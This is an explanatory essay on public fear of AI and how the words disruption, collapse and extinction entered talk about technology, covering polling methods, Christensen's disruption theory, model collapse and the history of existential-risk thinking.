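# Public fear of advanced technology and the spread of the words extinction, collapse and disruption

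## What is being measured, and by what kinds of evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people ordinarily do by thinking, such as holding a conversation, writing software or recognizing a face. People have long been uneasy about thinking machines, but since about 2023 politicians, journalists and the executives of AI companies have often talked about AI in the language of disaster, and pollsters have begun asking the public whether it could end humanity. Some scholars study this by counting words in newspapers and books, others study how people judge danger, and many polling firms ask people how worried they are.

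Polls in 2026 gave seemingly conflicting results on Americans' fear of AI. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited in June 2026, the same share as in 2023. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. Depending on which polls they read, someone could conclude that fear of AI levelled off three years ago or that most Americans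 fear for their lives.

### Four things that go by the name of fear

"Fear of AI" can mean an emotion, a stated concern, an estimate of probability or a wish for policy. The emotion is something a person feels, such as a tight stomach or a bad night. A stated concern is an answer to a pollster on a scale from "very concerned" to "not at all", and the respondent may have felt nothing about the matter before being asked. An estimate of probability is a judgment about how likely the harm is, which a person can make calmly. A wish for policy is a view about what governments or companies should do.

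Air travel shows that people's feelings, their judgments of risk, their actions and the policies they want need not match. YouGov surveyed 2,210 American adults in February 2026 for *Fear of flying* (2026), a report by the travel site The Points Guy. Of those who fly, 46% said that flying made them somewhat or very nervous, yet 74% in the same survey called airline travel somewhat or very safe. The two groups add up to more people than took part, so many people must be nervous about flying and also think it is safe. They have good reason to think so, since MIT News puts the worldwide risk at one death per 13.7 million passenger boardings in 2018–2022. Stated concern also differed from behavior: 46% of flyers said recent accidents had made them more nervous, but only 3% of those who knew of the accidents were cancelling trips. None of these answers shows what people want from the government,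 since a calm passenger who flies every week may want more air traffic controllers and a terrified one may think the present rules are fine.

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that people both assess a danger and have feelings about it, and that the feelings respond to things the assessment leaves out, such as how immediate the danger is. Many people therefore dread plane crashes, which they know are very unlikely, but feel little about car accidents, which are more likely. When feeling and assessment conflict, people often act on the feeling.

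Studies disagree about how closely the four are usually related. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between how much people worried about a hazard and how large they judged its risk to be. By contrast, *The changing nature of worry about COVID-19 among the English public*, an analysis of 73 national surveys from 2020 to 2022, found that worry was strongly associated with perceived risk to oneself (an odds ratio of about 3.4, where 1 would mean no link). It found no link between worry and the belief that the government had put the right measures in place.

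Studies also disagree about what makes people want action. *Consequences of perceived risk* (Sjoberg, 1999) reports two studies, one of them of home insurance customers, in which demand for reducing a risk followed the severity of the harm, not its probability. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, which compared 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis with 150 nonexperts, found that the desire for action followed worry, which in turn followed probability. The mix of hazards and the wording may explain some of the disagreement. With AI, nobody can safely infer one answer from another. If severity drives the demand for action, a person who thinks extinction very unlikely may still want strict rules, because the loss would be total. The Quinnipiac University Poll finding that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards therefore measures support for a policy,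 not how likely those people think disaster is.

Concern also differs from salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind without prompting. In a poll of registered voters from early summer 2026, 27% called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (The Argument, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

### What the alarming words refer to

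A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable AI models. A model is the trained program that runs a product like a chatbot. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Many warnings of extinction concern superintelligence or systems approaching it, but a person answering a poll about "AI" may be thinking of the chatbot on their phone.

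An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived it.

The slang term p(doom), short for "probability of doom", means a person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. People often give the number without specifying the catastrophe or the date, which makes estimates hard to compare. Two people who both say 10% may mean different things, such as extinction by 2035 or a very bad century. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reports that the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who works on making AI systems behave as their makers intend, put his personal odds of AI killing humanity within the next decade at over 10%. This estimate specifies an outcome and a period, but it is still one man's judgment, and there are no past extinctions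 by AI to check it against.

Four words for bad outcomes are worth keeping apart by what would be lost.

- **Extinction** takes everyone now alive, and with them every later generation. Nobody remains to recover.
- **A catastrophe** takes lives or welfare on an enormous scale but leaves survivors who can rebuild. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of the people of Europe, and Europe went on. The word has no agreed lower limit, so writers use it for very different amounts of damage.
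- **Societal collapse** takes the institutions: government, law, trade, the supply of food and power. Many people may die in it or comparatively few. Societies have collapsed many times, usually in one region while life elsewhere continued.
- **Economic disruption** takes jobs, incomes and the value of skills or firms. For the person who loses a livelihood it can be a disaster, but the society around that person still works, and some other people usually gain.

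Disruption, collapse and extinction could lead to one another, and speakers do not always distinguish between them. A headline about "collapse" may concern a share price. Someone who tells a pollster that AI will do great harm may be thinking of unemployment. Worries about jobs and about survival can both be real and can rise at different times, and combining them as "fear of AI" hides that.

### What each kind of evidence can show

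A word count measures how often a word occurs each year in a corpus, a large, searchable collection of texts. It can date a rise fairly well and show which kind of publication used the word early. Raw totals are misleading when the corpus changes size. If 10 articles in 1,000 mention extinction one year and 50 in 10,000 do so later, the count has grown fivefold while the share has halved. A count also doesn't distinguish the extinction of the dodo from that of humanity, or a disrupted train service from a disrupted industry. Somebody has to examine the surrounding words to detect semantic broadening, in which a word with a narrow sense comes to cover many more cases. Frequent use of an alarming word doesn't prove that people are alarmed, since they may use it often because it has lost its force.

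Content analysis gets closer to the meaning of texts. People or software sort texts into categories set by the researchers, such as whether an article presents AI as a danger, a business story or a scientific advance. In careful studies, two coders work separately on some of the same articles, and the researchers report how often they agreed. The method can establish how common a given framing is, meaning a choice of which aspects of an issue to stress. The results hold for the outlets and search terms the researchers chose, and a search for "AI risk" will tend to find articles that discuss risk. The method doesn't show how readers interpreted the articles or how much of them they read.

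For a single episode, such as an open letter or a resignation, a case history is more useful. The historian uses documents and dates to establish who issued a warning, which outlets repeated it and how soon legislators responded. The order of events can rule out some explanations, since a speech cannot have caused a shift in opinion that came before it. But the historian cannot observe what would have happened without the warning, and so cannot measure how much difference it made. Case histories also suffer from selection bias, because people seldom write about warnings that failed to catch on.

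Surveys gather evidence from people rather than texts, and their accuracy depends heavily on how pollsters find respondents. A probability sample is drawn at random from a list that covers the population, such as home addresses. Pew's panel and the one behind AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025) both use this method. Random selection lets statisticians calculate how far the result is likely to be from the truth, but they cannot calculate the effect of refusals or leading questions. Even a perfect sample can yield shallow opinions if respondents have hardly considered the subject.

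An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers from which a pollster selects and weights respondents to match the country in age, sex, education and similar traits. YouGov's flying survey used a non-random sample with quotas and weights of this kind. Such polls are quick and cheap, which is why so many appear within days of a news event. They can track sudden changes and compare groups. But people who volunteer for online surveys may differ from others in ways that weighting cannot correct, which is a particular concern when the question is about computers.

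Press reports can also distort the results of either type of poll. The Points Guy reported in a headline that 74% of flyers had at least some nerves, but that total includes the 27% who chose "not very nervous".

Only a randomized experiment gives direct evidence of cause. Researchers randomly assign people to read one of two texts, such as a warning of extinction or an article about gardening, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the text. But the setting is artificial. Outside the experiment, people choose what they read, see the warning alongside rebuttals and jokes, and forget. An effect measured ten minutes after reading may be gone in a month, and few researchers measure it again that late.

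### Sampling error, snapshots and trends

Even a flawless random sample will miss the true figure by a little, through the luck of who happens to be in it. Pollsters express this sampling error as a margin. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

and it is widest when *p* is one half. For 2,000 people it comes to 2.2 percentage points, the figure in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a national survey of that size. If a pollster could repeat such a survey many times, about 95 in every 100 results would fall within 2.2 points of the truth. For a subgroup of 200, perhaps the youngest adults, the margin is about 7 points, so small differences between age groups often mean nothing.

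A smaller reported margin of error does not necessarily mean a better poll, because the pollster may not have accounted for weighting and panel design. AP-NORC interviewed 1,112 adults and reported a margin of 4.1 points, while the formula for a simple random sample gives 2.9. The difference most likely reflects weighting and the design of the panel. When some respondents count for more than others, a sample carries less information than its size suggests, in this case about as much as a simple random sample of 570.

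Measuring a trend requires asking comparable samples the same question, in the same words, at different times. Otherwise, a change in method can be mistaken for a change in opinion. In 2026 The Points Guy reported "a big improvement" because 37% of respondents called flying very safe, up from 27% a year before. But a different firm, the Harris Poll, had done the earlier survey, and nobody can say how much of the ten-point rise came from a change in opinion and how much from the change of pollster. AP-NORC had a better comparison, in which confidence in federal agencies to keep flying safe fell from 62% in 2024 to 55% in February 2025. Both figures carry error, so the margin of error on the change is wider than on either one, roughly 5.8 points if the two polls were equally precise. The seven-point fall is slightly larger than that margin.

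The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions about AI from a probability-based panel surveyed in February–March and June–July 2026. With only two surveys, researchers can detect a change between those dates but can't tell a lasting shift from a reaction to one month's news.

Research on this subject addresses three questions. The first is how words like extinction, collapse and disruption spread into ordinary talk about technology, which researchers can study using corpora, coded news coverage and case histories. The second is whether the public has become more afraid. Only repeated surveys can settle this, and they must distinguish people who are more frightened from people who agree more readily once a pollster supplies the frightening word. The third is why experts and the public give different answers about the same risk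 or benefit. To measure this difference, called the expert–public gap, a researcher must put the same question to both groups and then find out whether they understood it in the same way.

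## How disruption and collapse became ordinary technology words

"Disrupt" comes from a Latin verb meaning to break apart, and for about four centuries English speakers used it almost entirely to describe damage. Merriam-Webster's *On the Disruption of 'Disrupt'* quotes a surgical book of 1563 on the "wounde disrupted or broken" and a sermon of 1626 on doctrines that disrupt the peace of the church. American newspapers of the 1840s and 1850s used "disrupter" for people who split a church or betrayed the government. Teachers still call a badly behaved child disruptive, but by the 2010s software founders were using the same adjective to promote themselves to investors.

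*Disruptive Discourse* (2024), a conference paper, traced the word "disruption" through *The Wall Street Journal*'s editorials from 1950 to 2019 and found that they went from treating disruption as mostly negative to acknowledging its possible benefits. The sample held 266 editorials, fewer than four a year, all from one conservative editorial board. That is enough to show the direction of the change, but not to date it closely or to show how people outside business used the word.

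### Christensen's theory

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, did more than anyone to give "disruption" its favorable sense. He and Joseph Bower introduced "disruptive technologies" in a 1995 *Harvard Business Review* article, and Christensen (1997) expanded the idea into a book, *The Innovator's Dilemma*. To learn why well-run companies fail, he studied makers of disk drives, which store a computer's data, because companies in that industry rose and fell quickly. Of the 17 firms in the business in 1976, all but IBM's operation had failed or been sold by 1995.

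Established firms led every improvement that their existing customers wanted, even very expensive ones. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million developing one new type of recording head. Christensen found this pattern when he compiled the specifications of every drive introduced between 1975 and 1994 to test his first explanation, that technology had moved too fast for these firms. The data disproved it. The leaders lost their position when someone introduced a smaller drive that their customers did not want. His figures for 1981 show why nobody in the old market was interested.

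| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Usual buyer | minicomputer makers | desktop computer makers |
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Access time | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Minicomputers were roughly cabinet-sized machines that many users shared. The new drive was slower than the ones minicomputer makers already used, held a sixth as much and cost four times as much per megabyte. But makers of the first desktop computers bought it because they needed a small, light drive with a low total price. Those sales paid for improvements, and within a few years the small drives held enough for minicomputers too. Only one of the four leading makers of 8-inch drives, Micropolis, became a significant producer of the next size.

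In the general theory, too, an established company improves its product for its most demanding and profitable customers until it offers more than many buyers need. A newcomer then sells a simpler product that is usually cheaper and, by the usual measures, worse, either to buyers at the bottom of the market or to people who had not bought such a product before. The established company sensibly leaves the newcomer alone because sales there are small and margins thin. The newcomer improves its product until mainstream customers find it good enough and switch, and by then the older company has little time to respond. Disruption is this whole process, which may take decades, and a newcomer can follow it and still go bankrupt.

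Many famous upheavals are not disruptive by this definition. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) argued that the ride-hailing company Uber did not disrupt the taxi business, because it started with people who already took taxis and offered them a better service. They counted Netflix as disruptive because it began by posting DVDs to film enthusiasts who didn't mind waiting, and reached the main customers of the rental chain Blockbuster only once it could stream films. Whether an innovation is disruptive also depends on the business it affects. In *Disruptive Innovation*, a later history of the theory, Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) noted that the internet was disruptive for shops but helped catalogue retailers do what they already did.

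### From a theory to a compliment

Few people who adopted the word kept to these conditions. Judith Shulevitz's 2013 New Republic essay *Don't You Dare Say "Disruptive"* collected examples of its spread, including a quarterly called *Disruptive Science and Technology* and a newspaper headline urging girls to be disruptive in class for the sake of their careers. The American Scholar describes gatherings at which speakers had the audience chant the word. Its meaning broadened from one way a small company overtakes a large one to nearly any upheaval in an industry, and the word became more flattering as it broadened. Merriam-Webster added the business meaning to its dictionary in January 2021.

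Christensen said in a video interview that choosing the word had been a mistake, because its many connotations let people use the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to do, as Telecare Aware's *Soapbox Round 2* reported. Others thought he was too possessive of it. *Disrupting Mr. Disrupter* (2015), a column on Fernando Fischmann's site, objected that any cab driver could tell him whether Uber was disruptive. It also read the Netflix case the opposite way from Christensen, arguing that the company won by attracting Blockbuster's keenest customers. If informed people can't agree on whether Netflix was disruptive, it is not surprising that the distinction disappeared in ordinary use.

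In November 2015, Harvard Business Review's *Chart of the Week* (2015) presented the best-known count of the spread. It used a search of Factiva, a database of news and business publications, for "disruptive innovation" and "disruptive technology" in popular English-language publications, and reported a steep rise since 2010. According to the column on Fischmann's site, the number of articles rose from practically zero when Christensen coined the phrases to more than 2,000 in 2014.

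Christensen and his colleagues published a larger count in 2018. They searched Factiva and a second news database, LexisNexis, for the same two phrases and the plural "disruptive technologies", and found 66,773 general-interest articles from 1993 to 2016. They found 133 articles in management journals in the Web of Science, a database of scholarship. Use in the press rose slowly at first and then steeply, while management journals gradually cited the founding works less in the last decade of the period.

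The two press counts are hard to reconcile. A total of 66,773 articles over 24 years averages about 2,800 a year, which is higher than the figure reported for 2014 alone ("more than 2,000"), even though the early years contributed almost nothing. The second database, the extra phrase and a wider choice of publications may account for the difference. Both counts support a large rise in the phrases, but neither reliably measures its size, and neither is adjusted for the number of articles in the databases. Neither includes "disruption" on its own. Feloni (2015), in *4 common misconceptions about disruption from Clay Christensen*, wrote that "disruption" had been mentioned more than 2,000 times in a year, but his figure appears to be the count for the two phrases.

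### Lepore's attack and the replies

Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, attacked both the theory and the fashion for it in *The New Yorker* in June 2014. She argued mainly that Christensen's cases did not support him (summarized in Slate, 2014). Seagate, a disk-drive maker he had presented as a victim, was still a leader in the industry, and many of the newcomers had failed. U.S. Steel, supposedly undone by small mills that melt scrap, was still the largest American producer, and she blamed its troubles more on labor relations. She added that Christensen had expected the iPhone to fail and that an investment fund based on the theory had quickly closed. She also thought the reasoning was circular, because any company that failed could be said not to have disrupted itself in time.

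Lepore also objected that schools, hospitals, churches and newspapers have duties to pupils, patients, worshippers and readers, so an argument about disk drives is no reason to disrupt them. This second objection would hold even if the theory were true. Eric (2014), in *Lepore on disruption*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, found it the more interesting of the two and noted that she gave it little space. Shulevitz had already made a version of it, citing school districts where schools closed and teachers left under administrators who had promised disruption.

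In an interview excerpted in History News Network's *Harvard business school professor stunned by Jill Lepore's attack on his book*, Christensen welcomed Lepore's complaint about the "almost random use" of the word "disruption". He angrily rejected the rest of her criticism, saying that his later books had answered every point. Michael Raynor, his co-author, replied in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples* that a company can disrupt an industry without destroying its rivals or staying on top forever. He cited the steel industry, where U.S. Steel had revenue of $4.4 billion in 1966 and Nucor, the small-mill company, had $21 million. By 2012, each had revenue of a little over $19 billion. Christensen had neither launched nor managed the fund.

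Raynor's argument about steel is stronger, but four cases cannot settle whether a general theory holds. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2015, reports a more systematic test. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh took all 77 examples from two of Christensen's books and asked at least one expert on each whether the case fitted four elements of the theory. In 78% of cases the experts did not think the older companies had offered more than customers needed. In 39% they thought those companies had been unable to respond, and in 38% the companies had not foundered. Only seven cases, or 9%, showed all four elements. Expert opinion can be mistaken, and requiring all four elements at once is strict. Still, Christensen and Raynor had chosen these cases to illustrate the theory, and Raynor's point that rivals need not collapse does not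 address the finding that most of the older companies had not offered more than customers needed, in the experts' view.

Konno (2026) reviewed 149 documents and lists ambiguity, overuse, difficulty of testing and weak prediction among the continuing criticisms of disruptive innovation theory, which has nonetheless spread to health care, education and tourism. The spread of the word "disruption" evidently did not depend on the theory being right.

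### Collapse: societies, markets and models

Unlike "disruption", "collapse" never became a compliment when it entered discussions of technology. Scholars gave it a technical meaning in the study of past societies, popular writers applied it to the future of the whole world, and computer scientists used it for much smaller failures.

Joseph Tainter, an American anthropologist, defined collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) as a rapid and substantial loss of social and political complexity. In his account, societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, laws and specialists, all of which require resources. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less, until people devote a great deal of their resources just to keeping what they have. Plunder covered the cost of Rome's early conquests, but later emperors debased the coinage to pay the army. A shock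 can then bring the society down, and some people may be better off afterward, such as peasants who no longer pay taxes to a distant capital.

Jared Diamond's bestseller *Collapse* (2005) brought the word "collapse" to a much larger audience and tied it closely to population loss and environmental damage. His most memorable case was Easter Island, where people cut down their trees and, he argued, their society then collapsed. Archaeologists and historians disputed his cases in *Questioning Collapse* (2009), and in 2024 geneticists who studied the genomes of 15 past islanders found no sign of the 1600s population crash that his account depends on.

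In 2015, Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens published a book in France whose title means "How everything can collapse". In it they proposed a field called *collapsologie*, a name they coined partly in jest. They argued that energy shortages, a warming climate and tightly linked supply chains could bring down industrial civilization. In a survey published in 2020 by the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, a French think tank, 65% of French respondents agreed that civilization as we know it would collapse in the coming years, compared with 39% in Germany. The statement named no cause, and respondents could have had in mind events of very different severity.

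Financial writers use "collapse" for a sudden fall in a price or the failure of a firm, as in the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. Christensen and his co-authors wrote in 2015 that a poor response to Netflix had led Blockbuster "to collapse". Blockbuster's customers went on watching films after the firm failed. Lepore connected disruption with collapse when she described disruption as a theory founded on "a profound anxiety about financial collapse".

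In machine learning, the building of programs that learn from data, "model collapse" is the degradation of a model trained on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 and published their main results in *Nature* in 2024. The mechanism is easiest to see with a simple model that learns only the average and spread of some numbers. It produces *n* new numbers, a second model learns from those, and so on. Any limited sample tends to miss rare values, so the next model underestimates how varied the data were. With the standard (maximum-likelihood) fit to a bell curve, the expected variance, a measure of spread, after *k* rounds is

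(1 − 1/*n*)^*k* × the original variance.

With 100 numbers per round, about 37% of the variance is left on average after 100 rounds, and rare cases disappear first. When Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a small language model on text from the previous one, a passage that began with medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails by the ninth generation.

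The damage depends on throwing the original data away. In the same study, keeping a tenth of it made the decline minor. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that in a simple mathematical model, the error stays within a fixed limit when developers add machine-made text to the human text instead of replacing it. Their experiments with language models also avoided collapse. The term had begun to broaden by 2025, when Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of "model collapse" in the research literature, some of them conflicting.

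### What a rising count can hide

Nobody seems to have published a count for "collapse" comparable to those for "disruptive innovation". A simple search would in any case be hard to interpret, as an invented example shows. Suppose a news archive holds these articles:

| Invented figures | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All articles in the archive | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Articles using "collapse" | 400 | 1,500 |
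| of which: a society or economy failing | 80 | 200 |
| of which: share prices, bridges, sports teams and so on | 320 | 850 |
| of which: model collapse | 0 | 450 |
| Alarming share of articles using the word | 20% | 13% |
| Alarming articles per 1,000 in the archive | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The number of articles using the word nearly quadrupled, partly because the archive grew. Their share of the archive also rose by half, from 2 to 3 per 1,000, because the word gained a new technical sense. The share of articles about failing societies had not risen by 2025.

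Eitan Pechenick and colleagues showed in 2015 that scientific texts make up a growing part of Google Books, the collection behind many popular charts of word use. Physicists routinely write about collapsing stars, so a rise in "collapse" there may not reflect more fear. *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (2023) criticized a study that had used changes in wording, among other evidence, to argue that science was becoming less innovative. It attributed most of those changes to the growing number of publications, and noted that "produce" had become rarer in both patents and English books. Someone who looked only at patents might have mistaken this general change in English for a change among inventors.

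"Disruption" has also acquired a technical sense. Researchers who study science score a paper as disruptive when later papers tend to cite it without citing the works it built on. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) objects that the score measures a habit of citation, and that as few as three later papers can produce a positive score.

Irony and complaint are even harder to detect. Shulevitz's essay repeats "disruptive" to mock it, but a search program would count the essay as one more article using the term. Some of the articles counted for 2014 may have been about Lepore's attack. Researchers can do better by measuring tone along with frequency. In *Tracking diachronic sentiment change of economic terms in times of crisis*, Fernández-Cruz and Moreno-Ortiz did this for "inflation" in business news around the Great Recession by combining software that scores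 the sentiment of the surrounding words with a close reading of the texts.

### Disruption as a threat again

"Disruption" never lost its negative sense. When Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, headlines described disrupted lives, trains and telephones while Silicon Valley was using the word as praise, as Nancy Friedman noted in a column quoted in *Hard to believe innovation wasn't always a good thing*. The favorable sense was an addition, mostly confined to business, where it survives. The technology site TechCrunch still called its annual conference Disrupt in 2025. But critics now treat even the business sense as an admission of harm. The Irish Times' *'Disruption' has become the most dangerous of tech concepts* argues that the word has come to glorify shutting down companies and valued parts of society.

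A startup founder in 2013 would have used "disruption" in a sales pitch. Talk about AI and jobs has moved the word further toward harm, because it now usually refers to disrupting someone's livelihood rather than a rival firm. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale University reported, as reassurance, that there had been no "discernible disruption" of the American labor market in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, listed disruption of the labor market among the dangers of powerful AI.

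The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* used "disruption" in yet another way, to mean jobs created plus jobs lost. It forecast disruption equal to 22% of jobs by 2030, from all causes and not only AI. That figure combines 170 million new jobs with 92 million lost ones, a net gain of 78 million. A reader who takes disruption to mean loss will overestimate the predicted losses almost threefold.

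"Collapse" has become a routine term for a bad test result. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported an "accuracy collapse" in AI models that reason step by step, meaning their scores fell to zero on the harder versions of some puzzles.

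## How extinction moved from philosophy and nuclear fear into talk about AI

English speakers first used "extinction" for putting out a fire, and later for the end of a noble family or the cancelling of a debt. Naturalists began applying it to whole species in the eighteenth century, when they had to explain the bones of animals that nobody had seen alive. Applying it to humanity was harder, because most educated Europeans believed that humans could not vanish for good.

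### Before the bomb

In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan distinguishes extinction from the apocalypse of ancient stories. An apocalypse has a moral meaning, and gods, souls or a reborn world outlast it, whereas after extinction the universe goes on with nobody left to value anything in it. Greek and Roman writers described disasters that killed everyone, but they expected people to return. Lucretius, for example, wrote of humankind perishing but held that time restores every loss in nature. Even in the 1700s, people who accepted that planets could perish generally assumed that other planets were inhabited too.

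Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, credits three sciences with ending this confidence. Geologists found that whole species had died out, and by 1800 Georges Cuvier had identified 23 of them. People who studied population began to treat humanity as a single species whose numbers could fall to zero. Probability theory let astronomers estimate the likelihood of dangers nobody had experienced, as Joseph Lalande did in 1773 for a comet striking the Earth. Writers took up the idea too. Coleridge imagined a scorched planet with "cities men-less" in a notebook of 1811. Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), about a plague, was the first full-length novel on human extinction, according to The Conversation's *The end of the world*.

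Émile Torres, a philosopher, dates the change later and explains it differently in Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023). In Torres's account, Christianity had made extinction unthinkable by teaching that every soul was immortal and that God's plan needed people. These beliefs weakened among educated people in the nineteenth century. Then, in the 1850s, physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics, which implied that the sun would burn out and leave the Earth frozen. This was the first threat to all of humanity that scientists generally accepted.

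The two histories mostly agree on events but differ on what counts as the start. Moynihan looks for the first people who could state the idea, such as Baron d'Holbach, who wrote in the 1770s that our species would disappear irreversibly with the Earth, while Torres looks for a danger with good evidence behind it. Moynihan considers the discovery one of humanity's "crowning achievements", because people can take responsibility only for a loss they know is possible. Torres describes a series of traumas. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of Moynihan's book, treats the fear as a "cultural paranoia" with a dark history. Moynihan and Torres both draw mainly on philosophers, scientists and novelists, so neither can show how many ordinary people ever thought about extinction.

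### The nuclear decades

The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 caused surprisingly little talk of extinction. According to the Salon essay, people at first saw atomic bombs as more powerful versions of existing weapons, which might wreck civilization but would leave survivors. Torres places the change in 1954, when the United States carried out Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and radioactive particles from it turned up in North America, India, Europe and Australia. The spread of fallout from a single bomb suggested that a war might poison the whole planet.

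That December the philosopher Bertrand Russell told a radio audience of about eight million that a war with many hydrogen bombs would bring "universal death". In 1959 the theater critic Kenneth Tynan coined "omnicide", the murder of everyone, and *Human Extinction* (Torres, 2024) has a chapter on the invention of omnicide. Moynihan found an earlier version of the idea in the work of a Russian prince, Vladimir Odoevsky, who in 1844 imagined an overcrowded humanity blowing itself up, though his readers had no means of doing it. Torres's evidence for a sudden change in the 1950s is mostly statements by eminent people, which are good evidence of public speech but weaker evidence of public fear.

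Jonathan Schell, a writer for *The New Yorker*, made the fullest popular case in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), published as the campaign against nuclear weapons was nearing its height. He argued that a full nuclear war might damage the ozone layer and other natural systems so badly that no one could survive, though scientists could not be sure of this or test it by experiment. He also argued that extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would prevent all future generations from being born. He concluded that people must treat even a small chance of extinction as they would a certainty, since "a fraction of infinity is still infinity".

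The problem with Schell's last step is that if any chance of extinction has infinite weight, nobody can choose between two policies that each carry a slight chance of it, and no other benefit can outweigh that chance. In 1984 Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, made the point about future generations without using infinities. He compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history.

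Arguments about AI now often use similar reasoning with ordinary numbers. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes the view of Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This figure includes only people now alive, so anyone who accepts the 0.1% can compare the benefit with that of other ways of saving lives, but the 0.1% is hard to justify.

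### Extinction as a climate slogan

By the 2010s "extinction" again referred most often to animals and plants, as biologists warned of a sixth mass extinction. Extinction Rebellion, a British protest movement, launched in London's Parliament Square in October 2018 with a name that could refer to other species, to humans or to both. In April 2019 its members blocked roads and a bridge in central London for more than a week. Later that year Oxford Dictionaries shortlisted "extinction" for word of the year but chose "climate emergency".

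It helped Extinction Rebellion that "extinction" could refer to other species or to humans, because scientists had strong evidence that species were disappearing and much less that humans would. The main international climate assessments project severe harm but not human extinction. Roger Hallam, one of the movement's founders, told the BBC in 2019 that six billion people would die this century. Climate scientists rejected the figure, and even that many deaths would leave survivors. The movement made extinction a familiar subject on placards and the evening news a few years before ChatGPT, but nobody appears to have measured whether this made it easier for people to use the word about AI.

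### Bostrom's definition

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the term "existential risk" for a category of risks broader than extinction. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover, and gives an example of each kind.

| Who is affected | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
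| A group or country | a recession | genocide |
| All of humanity | thinning of the ozone layer | an existential risk |

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but neither would qualify because recovery would be possible.

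He described four kinds of existential disaster, and only one of them, "bangs", is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", people live on but can never develop further. In a "shriek", humanity reaches a more advanced stage, but it is a narrow and poor version of what was possible. In a "whimper", an advanced civilization gradually loses the things we value.

Conversely, human extinction might not count as an existential catastrophe. The definition concerns intelligent life from Earth, and machine descendants could fulfill that life's potential after humans died out. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference page for AI safety researchers, avoids this oddity by naming human extinction as an example.

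Torres (2015) noted in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that by 2008 Bostrom had replaced "global" scope in his definition with "transgenerational", meaning that the harm reaches everyone who might ever live. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* refers to "premature" extinction and to the loss of potential for "desirable" development. Anyone applying that version has to decide which futures are desirable, and that judgment is hard to convey in a headline.

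In the 2002 paper, Bostrom treated AI as one of several possible causes of sudden extinction. He listed them in rough order of likelihood and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of tiny self-copying machines, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody turns off.

### From private dread to the fate of the species

For much of the twentieth century, "existential" called to mind existentialism, a philosophy about how a person should live in the knowledge of death. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, complains that existential risk researchers never discuss this history. Existentialists and their forerunners had thought about extinction. Nietzsche, for example, opened an essay drafted in 1873 with a fable about clever animals that had to die when their star cooled. Unlike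 Bostrom, who wanted to prevent extinction, Nietzsche wanted to know what it meant for a person's life.

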